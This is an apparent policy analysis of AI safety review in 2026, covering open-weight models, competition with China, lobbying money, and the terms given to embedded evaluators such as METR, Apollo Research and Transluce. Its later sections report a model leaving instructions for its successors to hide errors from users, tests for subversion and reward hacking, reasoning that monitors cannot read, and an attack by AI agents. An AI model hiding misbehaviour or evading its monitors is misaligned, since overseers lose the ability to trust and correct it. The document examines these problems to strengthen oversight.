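Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model on their own machines and alter it. Andreessen Horowitz wants the law to keep allowing this. Supporters say that open models prevent a few companies from controlling the technology and let outsiders study it. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wrote after Amodei's essay that a few leading developers would not solve AI safety "behind the closed doors" of their own laboratories. His view carries some weight because his company had just been the victim of one of those laboratories, although its business also depends on open models.

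Compulsory review could burden open models more than closed ones. The developer of a closed model can promise an examiner to filter requests and watch for abuse, but the developer of an open model cannot, because it loses control once people have copied the files. An examiner who insisted on such safeguards would in effect forbid open release. Many companies may be affected. Huang said at Dreamforce that open models had grown from about 30% of adoption at the start of 2025 to about 70%, according to ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026). He was on stage to promote a Salesforce model built on one of Nvidia's open models, and ETV Bharat does not explain how he measured adoption.

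A mistake before release matters more with an open model, which is a reason to review it first. A company can withdraw a closed model that proves dangerous, but nobody can recall an open one. OpenAI put its own open model through outside review before publishing it, which suggests that review and open release are compatible for models of modest ability. Honest reviewers might well refuse to approve a model that could carry out serious attacks without help, and the two sides disagree about releasing such models.

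### Competition with China

Sacks told CBS that if American companies paused all development, the Chinese "will race ahead", and he thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. If he is right, a rule that slows only Americans would not make the world safer. The most powerful models would still be built, only later and under the control of a government that American examiners could not inspect.

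This objection is strong against a long pause, but its strength against a review depends on how long the review takes. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. A year-long certification process, like an aircraft's, would use up all of that lead, while a 30-day test would use a small part of it. A test at release need not delay training of the next model. The waiting period in Amodei's November proposals would cause a longer delay.

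The argument is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's invitation to "go ahead" and slow down, since a voluntary delay gives China the same opening as a compulsory one of equal length. He can reply that if only two companies delay voluntarily, Meta, Google and xAI can continue. That is true, but the careful companies would then fall behind while the race went on at nearly the same speed.

Altman accepts that pacing has drawbacks but says that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft has suggested that China may be less of an obstacle than Sacks supposes, because both countries worry about safety failures and hacking, so developers everywhere should have an interest in common standards. That shared interest would give negotiators a starting point, though it is far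 from a verified agreement.

### Investors at Tech Week, and some who accept review

San Francisco's Tech Week opened a few days after the Accord. On 7 October founders and investors packed a session on "investing in the forefront", one of a series of events organised by Andreessen Horowitz. ABC News reported that they said the government's hands-off approach would bring higher profits to companies building AI for defence and security. Kyle Stanford of PitchBook, which collects data on private investment, told the audience that the government was allocating $1 trillion to defence, including $13.5 billion for autonomous systems and AI. He said this had drawn more money into defence technology than ever before.

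The speakers were describing an investment opportunity, and their enthusiasm is weak evidence about whether review would make AI safer. Mandatory review might not even hurt most of them, since companies that put software in drones rarely train frontier models. The Pentagon can also write its own tests into a contract.

Other people with money at stake are more open to outside checks. Nadella, whose company is a major investor in OpenAI, wrote on 13 September that Microsoft supported independent auditors and wider work to make the proposals "more than just talk". He did not say that the law should require auditors, and he warned against leaving control to a handful of organisations. Gurley would accept regulation on his conditions. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, interviewed both Amodei and Huang at Dreamforce and afterwards combined their positions, saying that the laboratories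 can set their own pace but must be held accountable.

### Political money

By September, Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders had given more than $115 million in the 2026 election cycle, making them the cycle's largest disclosed donor. *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), a Polish profile of Andreessen in Spider's Web, cites The New York Times for that figure. George Soros had given just under $103 million and Elon Musk $85 million. These totals are not limited to AI-related donations.

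*Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) reports that some of the firm's money helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It also reports that the firm successfully pushed for Trump's December 2025 executive order, which was meant to weaken state AI laws. Johnston belongs to The Midas Project, which campaigns against the firm's practices.

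Companies that want regulation also spend money on politics. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and candidates who favour them. That is a large sum for one cause, but less than a fifth of what Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given to all their causes.

Andreessen Horowitz has access to government as well as money. Andreessen sits on the presidential science council that Sacks chairs, and on advisory bodies at the Pentagon and the Federal Reserve. Bloomberg reported in February that White House officials called the firm first before doing anything that affected AI, and a former official said its chief lobbyist could in practice veto proposed rules. The White House denied this. Any such veto had limits, because by the end of June the administration had restricted the release of both Fable and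 GPT-5.6.

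## The case that review run by the companies is not enough

Critics of company-run review disagree about what is wrong with it. Several people who have tested models for governments or developers want a public authority to set the terms of review. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks the debate focuses on the wrong harms. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, believes no company can build superhuman AI responsibly while racing the others. A testing law that satisfied the evaluators might do little to address Shoker's or Coxon's objections.

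### Who sets the test

Conrad Stosz led CAISI, the federal testing centre, before he joined the evaluation lab Transluce. In late September he observed that the developers were not asking for more oversight from CAISI, which was equipped to provide it. They planned to write their own auditing criteria and choose who would grade them, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Stosz was arguing against his employer's apparent interest, since Transluce has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and would probably gain from more private auditing.

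His criticism fits the Accord better than Anthropic, whose June proposal would have assigned testing to a government agency or licensed firms. But Congress has not passed such a law, so the developers still decide who does the testing.

Andrew Strait, who recently left the UK AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that AI, unlike restaurants, financial services or aviation, has no universal standards for safety and security tests. Without them, a developer can pick the evaluator whose methods suit it, and companies' results are hard to compare. Deb Raji, a researcher who has worked as an auditor, had made the same complaint at a workshop in October 2024, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024). She added that auditors had no protection against retaliation, and suggested studying how the Food and Drug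 Administration works.

Evaluators have since written their own voluntary standard, AEF-1, which covers working conditions and conflicts of interest. It says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra in five business days but got four. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall, but it could not make OpenAI wait.

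Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

David Robinson objects that the Accord is no substitute for law when new models arrive within weeks of each other, and SecureBio's experience fits that objection. Under voluntary terms, a company can decide at each launch how much time to give its evaluators, usually with a release date already in mind. A statute would set the minimum evaluation time in advance.

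Robinson wants more than a test before release. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he compares the precautions AI needs with those at a commercial airport, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash because other checks will catch the mistake. He says government can make that kind of redundancy an expectation, but he doesn't think legislation alone would be enough. In his resignation essay in The Atlantic, quoted in Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*, he urges people to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws".

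Satisfying these critics would require a standard written by someone other than the developers, a guaranteed minimum time for the evaluator, and an authority with the power to hold up a model that failed. The largest drawback is delay. A review of twenty business days would take four weeks, about as long as OpenAI had planned to wait between GPT-6 Astra and its successor. Either releases would become less frequent, which these critics might welcome, or evaluators would start on one model as soon as they finished another.

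There are also too few evaluators. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom campaigns for independent verification bodies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. A government agency would have to recruit from the same small pool and compete with some of the world's best-funded companies.

The developers can argue that they have moved faster than any legislature. Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in mid-September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. In October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. California has moved faster than most governments. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September, one setting standards for verification organisations and the other creating a register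 of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). But he only asked a group of experts to recommend, by November, whether to require embedded evaluators.

Government testers might not have been ready either, since much of CAISI's staff had been ordered to stop work earlier in the year.

This is a good reason to start with voluntary review but a weaker reason to keep it voluntary, since a legislature could take arrangements that already work and make them compulsory. Moving quickly also left Anthropic with a possible conflict of interest. Accenture has a separate business relationship with the company, promoting its AI tools to other businesses, and NPR found that the two firms' press releases did not address the possible conflict.

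### Inspectors in finance and aviation

Critics compare the present arrangement to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis, according to CNBC. Finance and aviation are the usual models for independent review, but inspectors in both industries depend in some ways on the companies they check. Their independence comes largely from rules about who can hire them, dismiss them and act on what they find.

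| Type of review in the US | Who appoints the inspector | Who pays | Who can act on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of a listed company's accounts | A committee of independent directors | The company | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and investors, who can read the auditor's opinion |
| Examination of a national bank | The federal bank regulator | Banks, through fees to the regulator | The regulator |
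| Certification of an aircraft design | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also authorises some of the manufacturer's employees | The public for FAA staff, the manufacturer for its employees | The FAA |
| Audit of an AI developer under the Accord | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | The developer and its board committee |

A financial auditor is the closest parallel to the Accord's "independent external auditor", because the company being audited pays the auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It also banned auditors from selling bookkeeping and many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A separate board inspects the auditors' work and can fine them or bar them from the business. The auditor cannot shut a company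 down, but its opinion is public. If it finds serious illegal conduct and the directors do nothing, federal law requires the company, or failing that the auditor, to tell the SEC.

Under rules like these, Accenture might have had to choose between promoting Anthropic's products and evaluating the company.

Bank supervision is closer to what Amodei had in mind when he cited banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, sends its own staff into them and can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice. It keeps most of its findings confidential, but that secrecy is easier to accept because the regulator receiving the findings has the power to act on them. Under the Accord, by contrast, an auditor's report goes to the developer's own board.

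The FAA decides whether an aircraft design is safe enough to fly, but it lets authorised employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, and in 2020 Congress passed a law that requires the agency to approve each of these employees and penalises supervisors who interfere with them. Another federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and publishes its findings. It cannot ground an aircraft, but it can criticise both the FAA and the manufacturer.

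The Boeing 737 MAX is a difficult example for both sides of the argument over AI. The crashes happened even though the law required the aircraft to be certified, so a mandate alone guarantees little. But Boeing's in-house reviewers had the backing of a regulator that could ground the aircraft, and evaluators inside AI companies have no regulator with comparable power to turn to.

An evaluator can also depend on developers without being paid by them. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it an incentive to keep relations "cordial". It also shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff. A developer that can withdraw access can pressure an evaluator in much the same way as a client that can withdraw a fee. A levy on every developer, like those bank regulators charge banks, would end the dependence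 on fees, but the law would also have to guarantee access.

Having the government appoint evaluators also carries risks. Curi (2026) noted in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, and an administration that chose the inspectors could exclude qualified people because it disliked their views. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. Rules on disclosure and recent employment are therefore more realistic than a search for examiners with no connections to the companies.

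### Harms that the reviews leave out

Shoker, now a senior fellow at the Risk and Security Lab of the University of California, Berkeley, objects to the focus of the reviews. "Once again we're talking about existential risk," she told the Associated Press, arguing that more immediate dangers get less attention. Her main example is armed forces already using AI systems to kill people in war. She thinks Silicon Valley is in a more comfortable position discussing future catastrophe than answering questions about mass surveillance, the environmental effects of data centres or hacking that has already happened.

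The proposals largely support her point about war and surveillance, since neither Amodei's June plan nor the Accord lists them among the risks to check. A model could pass every test they describe and then help a government choose targets or watch its own citizens. Hacking is a weaker example, because the summer's break-ins prompted most of the demands for review, and the Accord directs companies to prevent further break-ins.

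A review that met Shoker's objection would have to track how a model is used. Examiners would need to know which armed forces and police agencies had bought it, what they were doing with it and who had been hurt. Much of that information is secret, and the customer is often the same government that other critics want to put in charge of reviewing AI. A federal testing agency might be a poor judge of the Pentagon's own projects, so this kind of review would need courts, Congress or an inspector from outside the department using the model.

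Insisting on safety limits could seriously harm a company's business. Anthropic refused to sign a Pentagon contract without a promise that the military would not use its technology for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain threat, and Anthropic sued. According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), the label would have forced Amazon, Google, Nvidia and other companies to cut their business ties with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the defence official who accused Anthropic of inserting its "policy preferences in the middle of an operation", now sits on the president's Super Intelligence Force.

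Developers have a serious reason to want official review kept narrow, because an administration could use a broad power to judge harm to punish companies it dislikes. Amodei wanted to limit the government's blocking power to four risks partly for that reason, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests the worry is realistic. Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes from the same dispute that giving the government control of AI is dangerous, and would rather have developers build respect for liberty into the models. But a narrow test leaves military use and surveillance to other laws, and offers no protection against them if those laws are weak.

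### Coxon and the campaigns for a slowdown

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In the thread announcing his resignation, he wrote that neither company was behaving responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He said many people at OpenAI had not taken the danger seriously enough, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but wanted to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. In the Turkish version of the thread, published in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he calls this an arrogant gamble that should not start in a private company's internal chat.

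*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. In the same reply, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone over the next decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic was doing its best but was not on course to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The percentage is a personal estimate that nobody can check. His statement that Anthropic had no plan is better evidence, because he runs the relevant research and had reason to sound more confident.

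If a developer does not know how to make a superintelligent model safe, an outside evaluator can confirm that the developer followed its procedures but not that they will work. Coxon asked researchers whether they would want to start training such a model without a rigorous understanding of its mind. No current test provides that understanding. He believed Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere, but thought the solution was government intervention or a slowdown that every company joined.

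He was hopeful that American developers could reach an agreement, which he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made easier, but he was less hopeful about other countries. He wrote that preventing a global race might require costly steps, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. She was responding to a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and said action could not wait until 2027. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has given Congress "maybe a year" to act. Bernie Sanders has announced legislation to stop the construction of new AI data centres until strong national safeguards exist. His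 bill has a practical advantage over a ban on training, because building sites are much easier to see than training runs, but it would not affect data centres already in operation.

These measures would have much larger downsides than a four-week test. They would postpone whatever medical and scientific benefits better models might bring and hurt an industry that has driven much of America's recent economic growth. They would also have to bind China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Ruwitch that Chinese companies would follow their government, which has its own interest in safety. He said the government's "worst nightmare" would be a Chinese model attacking a critical system in China. Beijing's public response to Amodei's September essay was cooler, and a foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fearmongering and confrontation".

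The developers' best answer to Coxon is that there is still time to learn from models that are not yet so dangerous. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research gave them some support when he told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that today's models do not cheat at their tasks in pursuit of any long-term goal. But that evidence is little guide to how later models will behave, and those are the ones Coxon fears. Kokotajlo suspects that the companies' talk of caution serves mainly to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for stronger action.

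A slowdown would still require review. Inspectors would have to confirm that nobody was secretly training a more capable model, and somebody would eventually have to judge whether it was safe to resume. Coxon's demand for a rigorous understanding of the model could serve as the test, but researchers would first have to work out how to tell when they had met it.

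## How much outside evaluators may see and publish

Inspectors can find what a developer has hidden, such as a secret training run, only if the developer gives them enough access. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed in the autumn of 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, but on quite different terms. METR's team at Anthropic can publish its conclusions without the company's approval and uses much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk researchers. The evaluators at OpenAI have narrower tasks, and OpenAI has more control than Anthropic over what they can read, which employees they can talk to and how much of their evidence they can publish.

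In October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a later Reuters report, cites a person familiar with the talks who said this is hard to settle because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to how risky its models are. For example, the rewards a developer uses in reinforcement learning would be valuable to a competitor, but an evaluator may need them to work out why a model learned to cheat.

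### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. This access belongs to the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR was the only organisation in the top tier when Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) described the scheme.

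Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, material protected by lawyer-client privilege, and the models' architecture (how their parts fit together). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic worries about the architecture leaking because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it.

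These exceptions could keep important information from METR. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out. A new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out, and METR would need to know that to judge whether the monitoring still worked. Legal privilege could also cover a lot of information after a serious incident, because companies often have lawyers direct the internal investigation.

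METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information that falls into narrow categories defined in advance. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. Readers can therefore at least learn that the two disagree, and a company that redacted too much would risk embarrassment.

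In return, the six have signed binding agreements and work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but the team can't easily ask colleagues outside it to check a conclusion.

The new access is much wider than what METR had before. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a copy of Anthropic's February risk report that included five passages the company had removed from the public version. METR also had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A team with access to internal tools can find problems that it would not have known to ask about.

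"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to bank supervision, and Krell replied that big banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of examined procedures. He expected METR's researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week and hoped other developers would copy it. Both can be right, because six well-placed people may find serious faults even if they can't examine the whole company. If they report none, that is little evidence about the parts they had no time to examine.

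### SecureBio and Accenture

SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that had four days to test OpenAI's Astra, is in Anthropic's lowest tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

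Caution about publishing in this field is reasonable, because a detailed account of the information a model can provide could help somebody build a weapon. But requiring SecureBio to get Anthropic's approval gives Anthropic control over the conclusions as well as the dangerous details. Limiting redaction to narrow categories, as in METR's agreement, would protect those details while letting SecureBio publish its own conclusions.

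The rule also falls short of Anthropic's own standard. The company says evaluators of frontier models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish what they observe. SecureBio does not yet have the freedom to publish.

Accenture's role as an evaluator raises a question about independence. Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no stake in the developer and does not depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is to evaluate Anthropic's models, attack them to expose weaknesses and assess whether they behave as intended. But Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude.

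That work is probably a small part of Accenture's revenue, but a damaging evaluation could still hurt sales of a product its consultants recommend. When Anthropic announced the METR arrangement, it said its other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so there is still time to deal with the conflict of interest. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face has unusual first-hand experience of an attack by AI agents, but its future owner, Nvidia, sells chips to AI developers.

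### OpenAI's principles for assessors

OpenAI published its terms for outside assessors on 22 September, before it signed any of the November agreements. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts, wrote the document, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. It relies on safety claims, which are specific statements about a model's safety that evidence can test. Each claim should specify the risks and conditions it covers, and its assumptions and limits. For example, a developer might claim that agents in a certain training environment cannot reach the internet. Several such claims make up a safety case.

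OpenAI wants assessors to work in four areas:

- **Safety cases.** Assessors check whether the evidence supports the claims, whether the team kept to the conditions, and whether training rewards deception or getting round restrictions.
- **Safeguards.** They test whether the defences withstand jailbreaks and keep people from getting dangerous help with cyberattacks or biology. OpenAI offers "grey box" access for this, which usually means that testers know something about how a system works inside but cannot see all of it.
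- **Capabilities.** They measure what models can do in chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement.
- **Incidents.** They investigate serious cases of misaligned behaviour.

Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists several of the principles for these areas. The developer and the assessor agree on clearly defined questions in advance. Access is proportionate to those questions and stays within legal, security and intellectual property limits. Assessors must be competent and independent, use transparent methods, and publish in a way that protects confidential information. The developer gets time to fix what the assessors find before they publish, and may request redactions.

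Starting from written claims has an advantage, because a precise claim can be shown to be false. But an assessor who must keep to the developer's own claims may miss a danger that nobody at the company thought of, the kind outsiders are most needed to find.

Researchers who find software flaws customarily give developers time to fix them before publishing, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. That reason does not apply when an assessor finds that a company has broken its own safety rules. Unless the agreement limits the delay, publication could also be held back until after the model is released.

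### Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised assessors some of the resources its researchers use, depending on the evaluation. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, discussions with staff and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training).

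Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will send six people to OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions, for instance by weakening the controls on its successors. OpenAI had reason to want this checked. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training, OpenAI had found GPT-5.6 Sol leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users.

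Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will test: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The evidence for the first three claims depends heavily on the fourth, because clean records would prove little if a model could plan subversion without leaving readable traces. No number of clean records could fully prove the first three claims, though a single clear case of subversion would disprove one of them.

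Apollo can examine the relevant code and data, the model's reasoning and rewards in reinforcement learning, and some unreleased models. Its access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step. El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad* reports that Apollo thinks truly independent oversight would require employee-level access.

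Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on the remaining claims. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. Under the strictest condition, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

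The condition has a sensible purpose, because employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip. But an auditor would normally decide for itself whether a witness was reliable, whereas here the company being assessed can keep a true statement out of the report until Apollo finds other proof.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. It will assess the tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking that OpenAI runs on its models after their initial training. This is useful because OpenAI admitted in July that its existing tests had missed failures in a model trained for long tasks.

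Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the conditions of access. Transluce's staff will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use. They can read the models' raw chains of thought (the text a model produces as it works through a problem), many records of past training and test runs, and documents from safety cases. They can also request more during the pilot, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant each request. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its findings.

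OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. It does not pay Transluce, but it covers computing costs and provides equipment and temporary workspace. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI may read it first and request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". The latter includes almost everything an embedded evaluator learns. Anthropic's agreement with METR limits redactions to narrow categories defined in advance.

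Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the activity in the attack on Hugging Face came from such a model. If Transluce found similar faults in another internal model, it could not describe them to the public or to companies the model might attack. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive a complete version of the report and could act on it. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly.

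### METR and Goodfire at OpenAI

METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can query checkpoints from the run and examine records of the model's task attempts and of monitoring alerts. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, which gives it more freedom than an assessor with a fixed list of claims, but only for this run. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors, after a recent exercise in which METR tried to find the monitors' weak points.

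Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. It specialises in interpretability, which means studying a model's internal workings to explain its behaviour, and it will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it plans to publish some. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but a firm whose main task is to help the developer improve its models is not well placed to tell the public whether those models are safe.

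### The terms compared

None of the four can read OpenAI employees' internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR report, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). The table compares METR's agreement at Anthropic with the two at OpenAI whose terms are best known.

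| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion by models | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Duration | Unclear | Four months | Six weeks |
| Approval of the evaluator's staff | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI approves each person |
| Conversations with employees | As with a colleague, apart from the excluded subjects | Only employees OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | Only researchers OpenAI has approved |
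| Internal messaging | Unclear, but internal tools are on a par with those of Anthropic's risk teams | No Slack | No Slack |
| Payment | None, since METR takes no money from AI companies | Unclear | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
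| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports; OpenAI must confirm what employees said unless Apollo can prove it | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Appeal | METR can criticise redactions publicly | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee; Transluce can also report the effect of restrictions |

OpenAI's terms also vary by assessor. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI give each assessor different amounts of time and access. Some variation is reasonable, because a study of training rewards needs different material from a study of test quality. But it also makes it easier for a developer to keep any single assessor from seeing how all the material is related.

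### Altman's pledge

In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but the pilot falls short of that. Transluce, one of the participants, states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Von Arx pointed out that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and asked what kind of employee may discuss the company only with pre-approved colleagues.

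Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that Altman's phrase now looked like "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He argued that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had an employee's access instead of a contract for a specific job. Mowshowitz also found that OpenAI had not kept the pledge. He noted that its announcement cited the Accord instead of Altman's promise, which suggested a retreat to the weaker commitment. OpenAI can plausibly claim to have met the Accord's requirement. Mowshowitz still praised the choice of partners and the investigations, because nobody had forced OpenAI to arrange them, and hoped the pilot would lead to something closer to the pledge.

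Ahmad answered that OpenAI was giving "deep access" to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. This fairly describes some of the terms. Outsiders rarely see raw chains of thought, reward data or unreleased checkpoints, and Apollo may not need much more than these to find out whether a particular training run rewarded subversion.

Broad access helps evaluators find problems that nobody expects. The OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board in late May probably mentioned its concerns in staff messages. An assessor with deep access to one model's alignment tests would have had no reason to look at those messages, but one who could read the relevant Slack channels might have asked about the board.

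Slack access has drawbacks too, because a company's messages contain personal information, customers' secrets and legal advice. Employees may also write less candidly if they know an auditor is reading. OpenAI could exclude some channels, as Anthropic excludes certain subjects, instead of excluding Slack altogether.

OpenAI also had a legal reason to be careful. In the week of the announcement, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A published assessment could become evidence in such a case. That may help explain why OpenAI wants to confirm employees' statements first, but the legal risk also strengthens the public's interest in an unfiltered account.

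### Whether a standard exists

OpenAI mainly responded to its critics by saying that embedded evaluations currently have no standards. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expected to deepen its relationships with outside evaluators and share what it learned, so that the industry could develop best practices. OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

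OpenAI is right that no regulator or standards body has specified what an embedded evaluator must be shown. But it already had its own work to build on. It published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) in May, hoping to inform emerging standards, and followed it with its September principles.

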